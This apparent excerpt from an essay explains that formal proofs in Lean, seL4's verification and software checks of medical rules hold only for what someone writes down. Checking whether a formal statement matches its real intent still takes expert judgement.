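A mathematician must still judge whether the theorem stated in Lean is the intended conjecture. For example, when Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. If someone wants to prove that two quantities a and b are always equal and writes this as a − b = 0, Lean would accept a proof even if a were always 3 and b always 5. A Lean programmer would notice this mistake but might overlook a wrong definition of one of the conjecture's terms that a specialist in the field would see. Checking the statement of a deep theorem can therefore take both kinds of knowledge, though far less of either than checking the whole proof.

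The same division applies to software. Researchers spent about 20 person-years proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its formal specification. Such a proof covers only the properties that someone has written down.

Suppose a proof shows that single-threaded programs built from a certain software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. An auditor can trust that statement without reading the proof, but has to notice that it does not cover larger inputs or multithreaded programs, and does not rule out wrong results. To decide whether those limits matter, the auditor needs to know how people will use the library.

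Most medical and policy reasoning has no formal statement to prove. Whether a city should cut bus fares depends on predictions about passengers and on how the city values other uses of the money, and no checker can confirm either. Parts of a medical argument are easier to formalise. Software could check that a dose matches a patient's weight, or that a patient meets every condition of a written rule. But clinical studies have to establish the rule, and a doctor has to judge whether a patient's symptoms suggest a low risk. Software would reject the chest pain argument only if whoever formalised the D-dimer rule had included the exception for drugs like apixaban, which takes the same knowledge the auditor lacked.
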